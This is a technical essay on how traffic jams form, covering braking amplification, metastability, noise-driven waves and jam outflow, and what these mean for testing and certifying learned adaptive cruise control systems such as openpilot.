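# Acceleration limits, braking responses and traffic jams: what they mean for certifying learned adaptive cruise control

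## Traffic breakdown, metastable flow and adaptive cruise control

Traffic breakdown is the change from free-flowing to congested traffic on a road. It usually starts at a bottleneck, where the road can carry fewer cars than elsewhere, and the congestion can last long after the disturbance that triggered it. Engineers have collected data on traffic flow since the 1930s, yet traffic scientists still dispute what turns a brief slowdown into a lasting queue. In the classical account, the cause is braking. Each driver slows to a speed below that of the car ahead, so the slowdown deepens as it passes from car to car. In a rival account, the cause is acceleration. Once traffic has slowed, drivers do not speed up often or soon enough to dissolve the slowdown. According to *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025), the origin of self-sustaining traffic waves remains incompletely understood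 after more than seven decades of research.

The dispute matters in practice because cars now do part of the driving. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) regulates a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead by controlling acceleration and braking. Engineers write the rule that turns sensor readings into acceleration in older systems, but in a learned controller they train it on data or by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Certifiers must decide which part of a learned controller's behaviour to measure, and that choice depends on how jams form.

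### Flow, density, gap and headway

Flow is the number of cars that pass a point in an hour, and density is the number of cars on a kilometre of road. Flow equals density times average speed, so a lane with 20 cars per kilometre moving at 100 km/h carries 2,000 cars per hour. Drivers slow down as density rises, and past some density they slow so much that flow falls. A flow of 1,500 cars per hour can therefore occur in sparse, fast traffic or in dense, slow traffic, so measuring flow alone is not enough to determine whether the road is congested.

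The gap is the distance from a car's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, so a gap of 45 metres at 100 km/h is a headway of about 1.6 seconds. Chowdhury, Santen and Schadschneider (2000), in *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems*, instead measure headway as the time between two successive cars at a roadside detector, which is slightly longer because it includes the time a car takes to pass the detector. They also point out that long headways give a margin of safety while high road capacity needs short ones, a conflict that every designer of cruise control faces.

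On-ramps, lane closures, hills and accidents all create bottlenecks. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) cites a study of about 400 congestion patterns on the German A5 autobahn that found a bottleneck in every case. Drivers in a "phantom jam" see no cause for it, but the cause may be far down the road.

### From gap and speed to acceleration

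A car-following model is a rule that gives a car's acceleration at each moment. Orosz, Wilson and Stépán (2010), in *Traffic jams*, write the general form with three inputs: the gap, the rate at which the gap is changing (the speed difference between the two cars) and the car's own speed. One of the simplest versions goes back to 1959, and Kerner (2023), in *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic*, uses it to represent ACC:

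a = K₁(g − τv) + K₂(u − v)

Here a is the acceleration, g the gap, v the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead and τ the desired time headway. The constants K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a speed difference. Kerner takes τ = 1 s, K₁ = 0.3 s⁻² and K₂ = 0.9 s⁻¹. A car at 30 m/s that is 28 metres behind a car at 29 m/s is two metres too close and 1 m/s faster than the car ahead, so it brakes at 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 m/s². If the gap were 32 metres and the car ahead were doing 31 m/s, the formula would give an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The rule is symmetric because the same constants set both braking and acceleration, so changing either constant changes both. Limiting acceleration but not braking breaks this symmetry.

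The intelligent driver model (IDM), which traffic researchers use widely, has separate parameters for a maximum acceleration and a comfortable deceleration:

acceleration = A [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u)/(2√(AB))

A is the maximum acceleration, B the comfortable deceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s₀ the gap at standstill and T the desired time headway. On an empty road the last term is zero, and a stationary car accelerates at A. As the gap g shrinks towards the desired gap s*, the last term grows and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

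Models of human drivers often add a delay. Orosz and colleagues distinguish a reaction time of about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a desired headway of one to two seconds, and a relaxation time of one to ten seconds, which reflects the time a car needs to reach a new speed. The three are close in size but can have completely different effects on traffic.

### Metastable flow: why one slowdown fades and another grows

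Traffic flow is metastable when it recovers from small disturbances but breaks down after one above a critical size. This occurs at densities between those where traffic returns to an even flow after any disturbance and those where the slightest disturbance grows.

Orosz, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Exciting traffic jams*, found the critical size of a disturbance by simulating 33 identical cars on a circular road. All the cars moved at about 87 percent of their drivers' desired speed until one driver tapped the brake. When that car lost 30 percent of the desired speed, the disturbance faded and even flow returned, but when it lost 30.5 percent, the slowdown grew as it passed back along the line and became a permanent stop-and-go wave. If the desired speed were 120 km/h, those losses would be 36 km/h and 36.6 km/h.

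Those figures come from one model with identical drivers and a single lane, but many models have such a threshold. Helbing and Moussaid (2008), in *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities*, describe how it depends on density. Below a first critical density every disturbance disappears, and just above it only a very large one can start a jam. The critical size, meaning the smallest disturbance that can start a jam, then shrinks as density rises. It reaches zero at a second critical density, where flow becomes unstable to any disturbance. They compare metastable traffic to supersaturated vapour, which stays a vapour until a large enough droplet forms. Physicists call this droplet formation nucleation, and traffic scientists use the same word for the start of congestion from a local disturbance larger than the critical size.

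In the circular-road simulations, the range of metastable densities was narrow when drivers reacted immediately and much wider when they reacted late.

Metastability also limits what linear stability analysis can establish. This common method considers only disturbances so small that a car's response is proportional to them, and metastable flow is stable against those. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) makes the same point for a related family of models, in which a sufficiently large local disturbance triggers jams in linearly stable flow. A test that uses only gentle speed changes would also miss these jams.

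### Three transitions, and a dispute about them

Congestion can take the form of synchronized flow or a wide moving jam. In synchronized flow, cars slow down but keep moving, and the downstream edge of the congestion, where drivers speed up again, usually stays at the bottleneck. In a wide moving jam, cars nearly stop and the whole region travels upstream, against the direction of driving, at roughly 15 to 20 km/h. According to the review *Traffic Flow Theory*, synchronized flow can carry almost as many cars per hour as free flow, while a wide moving jam carries few.

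Kerner's three-phase theory treats free flow, synchronized flow and the wide moving jam as separate phases, so traffic can change in three ways that matter for a cruise controller.

Free flow can turn into synchronized flow. Kerner simulated this on a two-lane road with an on-ramp where every car followed the linear ACC rule given above. Each lane carried 2,571 cars per hour, the ramp added 720, and free flow persisted. Kerner then raised the ramp flow by 180 cars per hour for two minutes, adding six extra cars, and returned it to 720. The congestion that formed at the ramp stayed there. With a ramp flow of 630 cars per hour, a similar queue dissolved. Above 726, free flow collapsed without any extra cars, after 51 minutes at 729 cars per hour and after 5 minutes at 780.

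Kerner had chosen the constants so that the cars were string stable, meaning that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back along a line of them. Breakdown in this simulation therefore did not need the car-to-car growth that the classical account relies on, but it did need a very full road. Two lanes can carry at most about 5,880 cars per hour when each car takes up 7.5 metres and keeps a one-second headway at 120 km/h, and the metastable range ran from 5,792 to 5,868. The simulation proves that the transition is possible among string-stable cars, in a band less than two percent wide just below saturation.

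Synchronized flow can give rise to wide moving jams. Treiber and colleagues describe this pattern in road data. Traffic is dense and fairly even near the bottleneck. Further upstream, small variations in speed grow, and some become wide jams while the others merge or die out.

Free flow can also turn directly into a wide moving jam, at least in models. The stop-and-go wave on the circular road formed this way, with the cars going from even flow to near-standstill without a lasting intermediate state. Researchers disagree about whether this transition occurs on real roads. Kerner holds that real breakdown leads from free flow to synchronized flow, and *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) rejects the classical models because their simulations produce the direct transition to a jam. *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*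 (2010) attributes the reported observations of direct transitions to invalid analysis of the measurements.

Researchers disagree about the three-phase division. Treiber and colleagues used simpler two-phase models, with suitable parameters and realistic disturbances at ramps, to reproduce the patterns that supporters of the three-phase theory regard as distinctive. They also doubt that synchronized flow exists as a separate state where there is no bottleneck. Their simulations show that these patterns alone cannot prove the theory, but do not disprove it.

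Much of this debate doesn't need to be settled to test a controller. Both camps accept that the downstream edge of congestion sometimes stays at the bottleneck and sometimes travels upstream, and testers can distinguish the two cases with a road detector or a simulation. The names of the three transitions usefully describe what a tester would observe, however many phases there turn out to be.

### What is inside a cruise controller

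An ACC has two main parts. A planner uses the sensor readings to choose a target speed or acceleration. A low-level controller works the accelerator and the brakes to carry out the plan.

In *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) followed this chain through openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. The radar provides the distance and speed of the car ahead 20 times a second. In the older openpilot planner, the desired gap is a fixed standstill distance plus the desired headway times the speed of the car ahead. The target speed is the speed of the car ahead plus a correction proportional to the difference between the actual and desired gaps. The software then applies several acceleration limits to the target speed.

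The low-level controller runs 100 times a second. At each step it moves its own speed setting towards the target speed by at most the permitted acceleration times 0.01 seconds. With a cap of 1 m/s², the setting can rise by at most 0.01 m/s per step, however far it is from the target. A feedback loop compares this setting with the car's actual speed and commands the accelerator or brake.

A car's motion can differ from what its planner commands. Zhou and colleagues found, in simulation and with a 2019 Honda Civic, that a slow low-level controller can make a car string unstable even if its planner is string stable in theory. Evaluating the planner's formula therefore can't replace evaluating the car.

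Later versions of openpilot replaced the formula with model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner repeatedly computes a trajectory for the next two seconds. It chooses the trajectory with the lowest total penalty for collision risk, a wrong gap, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A heavy penalty on acceleration can make a car slow to recover even if its acceleration never reaches a cap.

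A learned planner removes the formula. In the experimental mode of *openpilot 0.9.0*, the car drives at the speed that a trained model predicts a human would choose. The driver's set speed becomes an upper bound, and a separate car-following policy remains active. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai replaced the MPC systems in that mode with a learned world model, a network that uses knowledge of what happens next to supervise the driving model during training. The standard mode kept a classical car-following rule. A single vehicle can thus contain a learned planner, a handwritten following rule and handwritten caps, which together determine its behaviour in traffic.

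With a rule like Kerner's, an engineer can calculate whether the constants K₁, K₂ and τ satisfy a stability condition. A neural network is harder to evaluate, mainly because it has no such constants. Its response to a gap may depend on the camera image, on the last few seconds of driving or on situations that were rare in its training, so the evaluator has to measure it by experiment. The experiments need to cover more than braking, because a test in which the car ahead brakes could miss a fault in how the model chooses its cruising speed. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, earlier learned models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. The developers checked the new model by starting it at various speeds on an empty simulated highway and watching where its speed settled.

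### Three meanings of "acceleration limit"

Writers on traffic say that limited acceleration causes or prolongs jams, and they can mean three different things by it.

An acceleration cap is the largest acceleration that a car's controller may command, and an engineer can read it in the code or change it. The nearest equivalent in the IDM is the parameter A. When Treiber and colleagues varied only A, the model produced no stop-and-go waves above 1.3 m/s². Between 0.93 and 1.3 m/s² it produced patterns like those of the three-phase theory, and below 0.93 m/s² it produced the older set of patterns, without extended synchronized flow in light congestion. In the IDM formula, A also multiplies the braking term, so a higher A makes the car respond more strongly to a closing gap. A true cap leaves braking unchanged, so these results don't show the effect of a cap.

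A delay or reluctance to speed up affects when a driver accelerates. The driver may wait before following a car that has pulled away, or miss the chance to follow it, and then accelerate briskly. *Metastable States in Cellular Automata for Traffic Flow* isolates this effect in a model that divides the road into cells and gives stopped cars a lower chance of setting off than moving cars have of keeping their speed. That difference is enough to make flow metastable. Kerner's "over-acceleration" also belongs in this category, despite its name. It means accelerating out of a slowdown, for instance by moving to a faster lane, and the claim is that this becomes abruptly less likely once traffic is congested.

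Jam outflow is the number of cars per hour that leave the front of a jam. Nobody sets it directly, and it need not depend on the acceleration cap. Suppose that stationary cars are spaced s metres apart, measured from front bumper to front bumper, that each starts D seconds after the one ahead, and that all of them speed up in the same way to a final speed V. Once they reach that speed, they pass a fixed point on the road at intervals of D + s/V seconds. With D = 1.5 s, s = 7.5 m and V = 30 m/s, the interval is 1.75 seconds, which gives about 2,060 cars per hour. Acceleration does not appear in the expression, so halving it would make each car take longer to reach full speed but would not change the outflow, as long as the delay between cars stayed the same.

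In practice the delay may well change. In the simple model of Helbing and Moussaid, one relaxation time sets both how fast a car gains speed and how long after its predecessor it starts, so cars that accelerate slowly also start late and the outflow falls. This outflow is lower than the largest flow the road can carry before a jam forms, a difference called the capacity drop. Because the model ties acceleration and starting delay together, it cannot be used to determine which of them a controller's designer should change.

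A simulation or track test could show how acceleration and braking affect each of three transitions: free flow to synchronized flow, synchronized flow to a wide moving jam, and free flow directly to a jam. For each transition, the test would change one property of the cars and keep the others fixed. The candidates are the acceleration cap, the delay before speeding up, and the strength of braking relative to the car ahead. The test would also measure jam outflow, because a jam shrinks when more cars leave its front than arrive at its back. A property governs a transition if changing it shifts the flow at which the transition occurs or the size of the disturbance that triggers it. There is no reason to expect the same property to govern all three transitions.

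## How braking responses amplify a slowdown

Early traffic theorists wanted to explain why cars in New York's Holland Tunnel kept coming to a stop. Newell (1962) wrote that controls on the flow entering the tunnel had nearly eliminated the problem, although nobody clearly understood why the stoppages had occurred. In the late 1950s, one group at General Motors and another in Japan had already proposed a possible explanation, that drivers amplify a slowdown because they react to it late.

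### Late reactions and over-deceleration

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with a one-second headway, which is a gap of 30 metres. The front car brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and continues at 26 m/s. The driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later and copies the braking exactly. By the time both cars are doing 26 m/s, the gap has shrunk by 4 × 1.5 = 6 metres, to 24 metres. A one-second headway at the new speed needs 26 metres. To regain the missing two metres, the rear driver has to drop below 26 m/s for a while.

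This is over-deceleration, which means braking to a speed below that of the car ahead. The third driver faces a deeper slowdown than the second did, also reacts late, and brakes to an even lower speed. Kerner and Klenov (2025), in *Microscopic features of the effect of vehicle overacceleration on traffic flow*, describe the result as a growing wave of reduced speed that travels upstream. They reject this mechanism as the explanation of traffic breakdown, but note that it underlies most simulation tools that traffic engineers use.

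The mechanism works only when gaps are short. If the headway in the example were two seconds, the gap would shrink from 60 to 54 metres, but the driver would want only 52, so nobody would need to over-decelerate. Kerner (2023) objects in *Breakdown in vehicular traffic* that real breakdown begins at gaps too large for drivers to over-react.

The classical account also depends on how quickly cars regain their speed. According to the review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, most traffic models combine over-reaction with a chain reaction, in which the next car arrives before the slowed car has regained its speed and has to brake too. If the slowed car recovered sooner, some of that braking would be unnecessary.

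*Traffic Dynamics* (Chandler, Herman and Montroll, 1958) reported measurements in which a driver's acceleration was proportional to the speed difference from the car ahead about 1.5 seconds earlier, with a constant of about 0.37 per second. A driver closing in at 2 m/s would therefore brake at 0.74 m/s² about 1.5 seconds later. A long line of such drivers becomes unstable when the delay times the constant exceeds a limit, which *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) gives as one half.

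The measured values give 1.5 × 0.37 = 0.555, just above the limit. In this model, the fastest-growing disturbance has a period of about 17 seconds. It grows by a little under three percent from each car to the next, so it doubles about every 25 cars. With a delay of 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.48 and the line of cars would be stable. The measurements made the theory plausible, but they were too close to the limit to show whether ordinary traffic is unstable.

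*On the stability of traffic flow (report-II)* (1958) restates results from Kometani and Sasaki (1958) for drivers who keep a gap proportional to their speed. The results depend on the headway divided by the reaction time. A single follower settles down after a disturbance if this ratio exceeds 2/π, or about 0.64, and settles without oscillating if it is at least 2.72. A slow wave shrinks as it passes down a line of cars only if the ratio exceeds 2, so drivers with a one-second reaction time would need headways of more than two seconds for the wave to shrink.

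For ratios between 0.64 and 2, every driver recovers from a disturbance, but the line of cars amplifies it. Herman, Montroll and colleagues derived separate criteria for the two kinds of stability in *Traffic dynamics; analysis of stability in car following* (1959). Engineers now call these local stability, for one follower, and string stability, for the line. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) notes that string stability is the stricter requirement. A cruise controller can therefore settle smoothly behind a test vehicle and still make a slowdown worse for the cars behind it.

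### The string-stability condition for adaptive cruise control

The same analysis works for the linear ACC rule, a = K₁(g − τv) + K₂(u − v). Take a line of identical cars in even flow and disturb it slightly. Let wₙ be the small change in the speed of car n, and yₙ the small change in its gap. Car n − 1 is the one ahead. The rule then becomes

dwₙ/dt = K₁(yₙ − τwₙ) + K₂(wₙ₋₁ − wₙ), with dyₙ/dt = wₙ₋₁ − wₙ

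Now let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. The follower's speed settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, and the disturbance grows if the follower's wave is larger. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the ratio G of the two amplitudes:

G² = (K₁² + K₂²ω²) / [(K₁ − ω²)² + (K₂ + K₁τ)²ω²]

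The disturbance does not grow if G² is at most 1, which means that the numerator is no larger than the denominator. After expanding the brackets, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω², this requirement becomes

ω² + K₁(2K₂τ + K₁τ² − 2) ≥ 0

For very slow waves ω² is close to zero, so the inequality holds for every wave only if the expression in brackets is not negative. Solving for K₂ gives

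K₂ ≥ (2 − K₁τ²)/(2τ)

Liang and Peng found this condition, and *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) states it with a strict inequality. For τ = 1 s and K₁ = 0.3 s⁻², the threshold is (2 − 0.3)/2 = 0.85 s⁻¹. Kerner's K₂ of 0.9 s⁻¹ is above this threshold, so the cars are string stable.

Lowering K₂ to 0.5 makes the line unstable, but only to waves with periods longer than about 14 seconds. Suppose the lead car's speed oscillates by 2 km/h either way with a period of 20 seconds. Twenty cars back, the variation is about 5.5 km/h with K₂ = 0.5 and about 1 km/h with K₂ = 0.9. A test that used only quick changes of speed would miss this difference, because even the unstable line damps quick changes.

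Stability depends on the desired headway as well as the constants. If a driver chose 0.8 seconds instead of one second, the threshold would rise to 1.13 and the same K₂ of 0.9 would fall short. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) uses constants that researchers had fitted to commercial ACC systems and concludes that those systems are string unstable.

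According to Kerner and Klenov, human drivers over-decelerate because their reaction time can never be zero, while designers can avoid over-deceleration in an automated car by choosing suitable constants. However, the derivation assumes that the car carries out each command immediately and never reaches an acceleration or braking limit.

### Why a linear rule cannot show which side causes jams

The equations still hold if every wₙ and yₙ changes sign. So for each slowdown that deepens from car to car, there is a matching speed increase that grows at the same rate. G describes both, so no calculation based on it can show whether braking or acceleration causes jams.

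A simulation in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) illustrates the symmetry. Nine ACC cars followed a leader, with both constants set to 0.5 and a headway of 0.75 seconds, shorter than the 1.24 seconds or so that the condition above would require. The cars overshot markedly when the leader braked and overshot again when it accelerated. For a linear rule, one could therefore attribute string instability to over-acceleration as readily as to over-deceleration, the cause Kerner and Klenov give for automated cars.

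The question of which side matters arises only when the symmetry breaks, as it always does for large enough disturbances, if only because a car cannot go slower than standstill. Many models are also asymmetric by design. The IDM caps acceleration at A but does not limit braking. In Kerner and Klenov's own model, drivers at short gaps respond more strongly to a slower car ahead as the gap shrinks, while their response to a faster car ahead stays constant.

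Limits on a controller's acceleration and deceleration also break the symmetry. As late as 2013, *Nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles with limits on acceleration* noted that nobody had studied comfortable limits in depth.

### Disturbances above the critical size

Linear analysis leaves out the large disturbances that matter in metastable flow. Helbing and Moussaid calculated the critical size of these disturbances for a deliberately simple model. In the model, a car accelerates towards the free speed v₀ when the car ahead is more than a distance d₀ away, and otherwise brakes towards zero speed. A relaxation time R sets how quickly it approaches either speed.

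At low density, all the cars start from rest, evenly spaced except for one that is too close to the car ahead and has to wait. If that car pulls away before the car behind comes within d₀, the disturbance fades. Otherwise, the car behind must brake, and the slowdown moves back by one car.

In this model the metastable range runs from a density of 1/(d₀ + Rv₀/2) to 1/d₀. With v₀ = 30 m/s, R = 1 s and d₀ = 40 m, the range is about 18 to 25 cars per kilometre. At 20 cars per kilometre the average spacing is 50 metres, and a jam forms only if one car starts within about 37 metres of the car ahead. At 24 cars per kilometre the average spacing is about 42 metres, and one car starting just under 40 metres behind the car ahead is enough to cause a jam.

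The critical size therefore depends on whether one car leaves before the next arrives, which braking only partly determines. Halving R, which governs both braking and acceleration, would raise the lower limit of the metastable range from 18 to 21 cars per kilometre.

Orosz and colleagues showed why late reactions matter even when small disturbances fade. In their ring-road simulation, an unstable wave separates the brake taps that fade from those that cause a jam. In this wave, cars cruise at a steady speed except for one brief dip. The depth of that dip roughly determines how large a brake tap must be to cause a jam.

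In their model, the metastable range vanishes once cars adjust their speed quickly enough, provided there is no reaction delay. With a delay, the range persists even when cars adjust very quickly, so fast adjustment does not make up for a late reaction. In their simulated jam, the place where cars stopped and the place where they set off again both moved upstream. At first the two places moved apart, so the jam lengthened. Its length became constant only after both were moving at the same speed.

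Kerner's own simulations support the classical account of how wide moving jams form. In *Breakdown in vehicular traffic*, Kerner chose constants that prevent over-deceleration even at the shortest gaps. Cars travelled at 70 km/h, 19.5 metres apart, until one of them braked to a standstill, waited one second and set off again. None of the cars behind it had to stop, and each slowed slightly less than the one ahead, so no wide moving jam formed. The cars did not get back to 70 km/h, though, and the stop left a region of traffic moving at about 15.5 km/h. With other constants, over-deceleration returned and slow traffic produced wide moving jams. The dispute is therefore mainly about how free flow first becomes congested.

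### Drivers on a ring road

Experiments with human drivers can test whether car-following alone creates jams. In the best-known one (Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), drivers followed each other round a single-lane ring with no bottleneck. *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* (Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues, 2025) simulates the set-up with 22 cars on 231 metres of road. If each car is 5 metres long, the average gap is 5.5 metres. The drivers in the experiment were told to drive at 30 km/h, which at that gap means a headway of about 0.7 seconds.

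Stop-and-go waves appeared after about 150 seconds in Sugiyama's experiment and after about 320 seconds in a related one. This is strong evidence for one part of the classical account, because neither a ramp nor a lane change could have caused the jams. However, the conditions favoured jams. By Kometani and Sasaki's criterion, a line of cars with a 0.7-second headway is unstable if drivers take longer than 0.35 seconds to react. On a ring road, every car that leaves the jam also returns to the back of it, so the jam cannot dissolve because fewer cars arrive.

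The timing of the waves is harder to reconcile with the classical account. An unstable line of vehicles multiplies a small disturbance by a fixed factor in each interval, so similar runs should jam after similar times. Dufour and colleagues note that the waves appeared after irregular waits of one to several minutes, and at a given density sometimes did not appear at all. They take this as a sign of metastable flow.

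Their simulation shows how chance could do this without any linear instability. Each car follows the rule

acceleration = [λ(g − Tv) + (u − v)]/h + noise

where T is the desired headway of one second, h is the car's current headway and λ is 0.2 per second. The noise represents human error as random pushes that are independent from one moment to the next. Without it, small disturbances fade at every density. Dufour and colleagues raised the noise step by step and found that even flow gave way abruptly to stop-and-go waves at a strength of about 0.56 m/s^1.5. Noise of that strength, if nothing opposed it, would typically change a car's speed by about 0.56 m/s, or 2 km/h, in one second.

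Existing waves survived at noise levels too low to start them, but they died out before the noise reached zero. The noise therefore sustains the waves as well as triggering them. The waiting times in the ring experiments matched simulations with noise between 0.6 and 0.7 m/s^1.5.

Noise could not have this effect on a linear rule, because such random pushes do not change the stability of a linear model (Korbmacher and Tordeux, 2025, *Noise-induced stop-and-go dynamics*). The rule of Dufour and colleagues is not linear, because it divides the response by the current headway. A car that is too close therefore reacts sharply, while a car that has fallen behind reacts weakly and is slow to catch up. Dufour and colleagues attribute the waves to how the rule behaves far from even flow, which linear analysis does not examine.

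None of this proves that noise caused the waves on the real ring. Three of the four models the researchers tested did not show the abrupt change, and they acknowledge that large-scale traffic observations cannot distinguish between the possible mechanisms. They planned virtual-reality experiments to vary the factors one at a time.

### Twenty-five cars on a road in Hefei

An open road avoids the feedback that occurs on a ring. In January 2013 Jiang and colleagues sent a line of 25 cars along a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban road without traffic lights in Hefei, China. The leader kept to a set speed between 20 and 60 km/h in most runs and slowed to about 7 km/h in two of them. The other drivers followed as they normally would, without overtaking. Satellite receivers recorded each car's position and speed ten times a second. The team ran the experiment 12 times with the cars in one order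 and 23 times in another.

Each car's speed varied more than that of the car ahead, even though the leader's speed was nearly constant. At low speeds, the cars at the back stopped and started. So far this fits the classical account, since drivers passed on and enlarged disturbances.

Jiang and colleagues found that the variation in speed grew along the line of cars in a concave or roughly linear way. In the concave cases, cars near the front added more variation than those further back. This does not fit the assumption that every driver multiplies the variation by the same factor, which would make it grow slowly near the front and ever faster towards the back. However, Jiang and colleagues caution that any such curve must flatten eventually, because a car's speed cannot vary without limit.

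If each driver passed on the variation of the car ahead unchanged and added independent errors of a fixed size, the variances would add up, and the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number of drivers. The resulting curve would be concave, with the standard deviation doubling between the fourth driver and the sixteenth, and not doubling again until the sixty-fourth.

The drivers also did not keep a fixed gap at a given speed. One car's distance from the car ahead ranged from 30 to 60 metres at about 51 km/h, but in another run it stayed below 25 metres at about 56 km/h. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers ignore changes in the gap over some range as long as the speed difference is small, or that their preferred gap drifts over time. Either explanation would conflict with the classical models, in which a driver responds to any change.

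### When instability dominates and when noise does

Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, compared the explanations directly by adding two features to the IDM that they could switch on separately. These were random noise in the acceleration and "action points", where a driver holds a constant acceleration until the model's calculated response has changed by more than a random threshold. They then fitted the model to data from a Chinese platoon experiment in which the leader drove at 30 km/h.

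Instability alone did not reproduce the measurements. To match the amount of variation, Treiber and Kesting had to lower the IDM's parameter A to 0.5 m/s², far below the 1.25 m/s² at which the line becomes stable. Even then, the growth was convex, with variation increasing faster and faster towards the back, and the variation disappeared if the leader drove at a constant speed. Noise alone, with A set at the stability limit, gave concave growth and nearly matched the measurements. Action points fitted slightly better. The fitted noise corresponds to about 0.57 m/s^1.5 in the units of Dufour and colleagues, almost the same as the strength at which their simulated ring traffic broke into waves.

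Treiber and Kesting conclude that instability is the main cause of traffic waves on motorways, while noise or action points are the main cause at low desired speeds, as in city traffic or among cyclists. In a string-stable model of bicycles on a 140-metre ring, noise produced full stop-and-go waves, which vanished when they removed the noise. At typical car speeds, noise and action points did not produce realistic waves unless the line of cars was at or slightly beyond the stability limit.

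On this reading, the classical account still matters on fast roads. The experiments with human drivers that count against it took place at 60 km/h or less, where Treiber and Kesting would also expect human error to matter more. But their conclusion about fast roads rests on simulation, and they had no motorway experiment to check it.

Their analysis also shows why passing the string-stability condition is not enough. In a stable line of cars, noise produces waves that look much like those in an unstable line and travel backwards past about 0.6 cars per second. Well inside the stable range, speed variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the stability limit, so speeds in a line four times as far from the limit vary half as much. Kerner's ACC cars, with K₂ at 0.9 against a threshold of 0.85, narrowly pass the condition, so random disturbances should make their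 speeds vary more than those of cars with a higher K₂. A certifier who recorded only that both designs were string stable would miss that difference.

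## How acceleration out of a jam decides whether it lasts

Once a jam has formed, cars join it at the back and leave at the front, so it grows when inflow exceeds jam outflow and shrinks when outflow is larger. If 2,000 cars per hour enter a stretch of road that contains a jam and 1,800 leave it, the stretch gains 200 cars an hour, nearly all of them in the jam. If inflow falls to 1,600, the stretch loses 200 cars an hour until the jam is gone. This is true whether the jam began with a driver braking too hard or with an object in the road.

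*Metastable States in Cellular Automata for Traffic Flow* uses this balance to explain why some jams last. If cars left a jam at the road's maximum flow, cars in free-flowing traffic could not arrive any faster than that, and a small jam would dissolve at once. A jam can therefore last in otherwise free traffic only if its outflow is below that maximum, a difference known as the capacity drop.

Chance also affects the start and the end of a jam differently, and a driving habit that rarely causes a jam can still make jams last much longer. Nagel, Kayatz and Wagner point out in *Breakdown and recovery in traffic flow models* that a jam can start anywhere, so the chance that one starts in a given second grows with the length of the road. A jam ends by chance only if all the cars in it happen to make the right moves, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of cars.

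### Slow-to-start rules

A slow-to-start rule lowers jam outflow by making stopped cars take longer to move off. The best-known versions extend the Nagel–Schreckenberg model, a cellular automaton (CA) in which position, time and speed all change in whole steps. A cell is 7.5 metres long and a time step lasts about one second, so a speed of 5, meaning five cells per step, is about 135 km/h. In each step, every car raises its speed by one unless it is already at top speed. It then slows, if necessary, so that its speed is no greater than the number of empty cells ahead. It loses one more unit of speed with a small "braking probability", and then it moves.

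In *Metastable States in CA models for Traffic Flow*, Barlovic, Santen and colleagues set the top speed to 5 cells per step and the braking probability to 0.01 for moving cars and 0.5 for stopped ones. A stopped car with a clear road fails to start half of the time, so the car at the front of a jam waits 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 steps on average. During that wait, the previous car drives away at an average of 4.99 cells per step, so the spacing, including the cell that a car occupies, is 2 × 4.99 + 1 = 10.98 cells. The outflow is 4.99/10.98, or about 0.45 cars per step (roughly 1,640 cars per hour).

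If stopped cars also had a braking probability of 0.01, the average wait would be 1.01 steps and the outflow about 0.83 cars per step, or 2,970 per hour. This higher figure is an estimate, because the formula ignores interactions between cars that have just left the jam, which matter when cars are six cells apart.

Hesitation alone nearly halves the outflow here. The cars accelerate at 7.5 m/s² in both cases, much harder than ordinary drivers do. The formula does not include acceleration, as in the earlier calculation for cars that start D seconds apart.

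Because the outflow from a jam is low, the same density can produce two different flows. At 0.15 cars per cell, or 20 cars per kilometre, evenly spaced cars on a ring road produce a flow of 0.75 cars per step. If the ring already contains a jam, the flow is (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. Barlovic and colleagues obtained the higher flow by gradually adding cars to free traffic and the lower one by gradually removing cars from jammed traffic. The two flows become equal at about 0.09 cars per cell, where the average spacing matches the spacing of cars leaving a jam. Just above that density, the length of the jams in the simulation fluctuated until it happened to reach zero, and then no new jam formed.

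In a simulation of 60 cars on a 3-kilometre ring, even flow lasted about 90,000 steps, or 25 hours, before random braking by moving cars caused a jam. The separate braking probability of 0.5 applies only to cars that have already stopped, so it could not have made the first stop happen sooner. After that stop, it kept the outflow from the jam below the flow arriving from behind.

Other slow-to-start rules have similar effects. In one, a stopped car hesitates only when there is exactly one empty cell ahead of it. In another, a car hesitates after the car ahead has forced it to brake. Cars in these models can stop from top speed in a single step, but *Metastable States in Cellular Automata for Traffic Flow* still found two possible flows at the same density with both rules, and concluded that metastability does not depend on realistic braking.

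### What single-car data show about slow starting

The evidence that real drivers hesitate is less direct. In *Modelling traffic flow fluctuations*, Wagner analysed records of individual cars in the left lane of the German A3 autobahn. The detector measured speeds and headways but not acceleration, so Wagner counted a car as accelerating if it passed at least 0.5 m/s faster than the car ahead had, and as braking if it passed at least 0.5 m/s slower.

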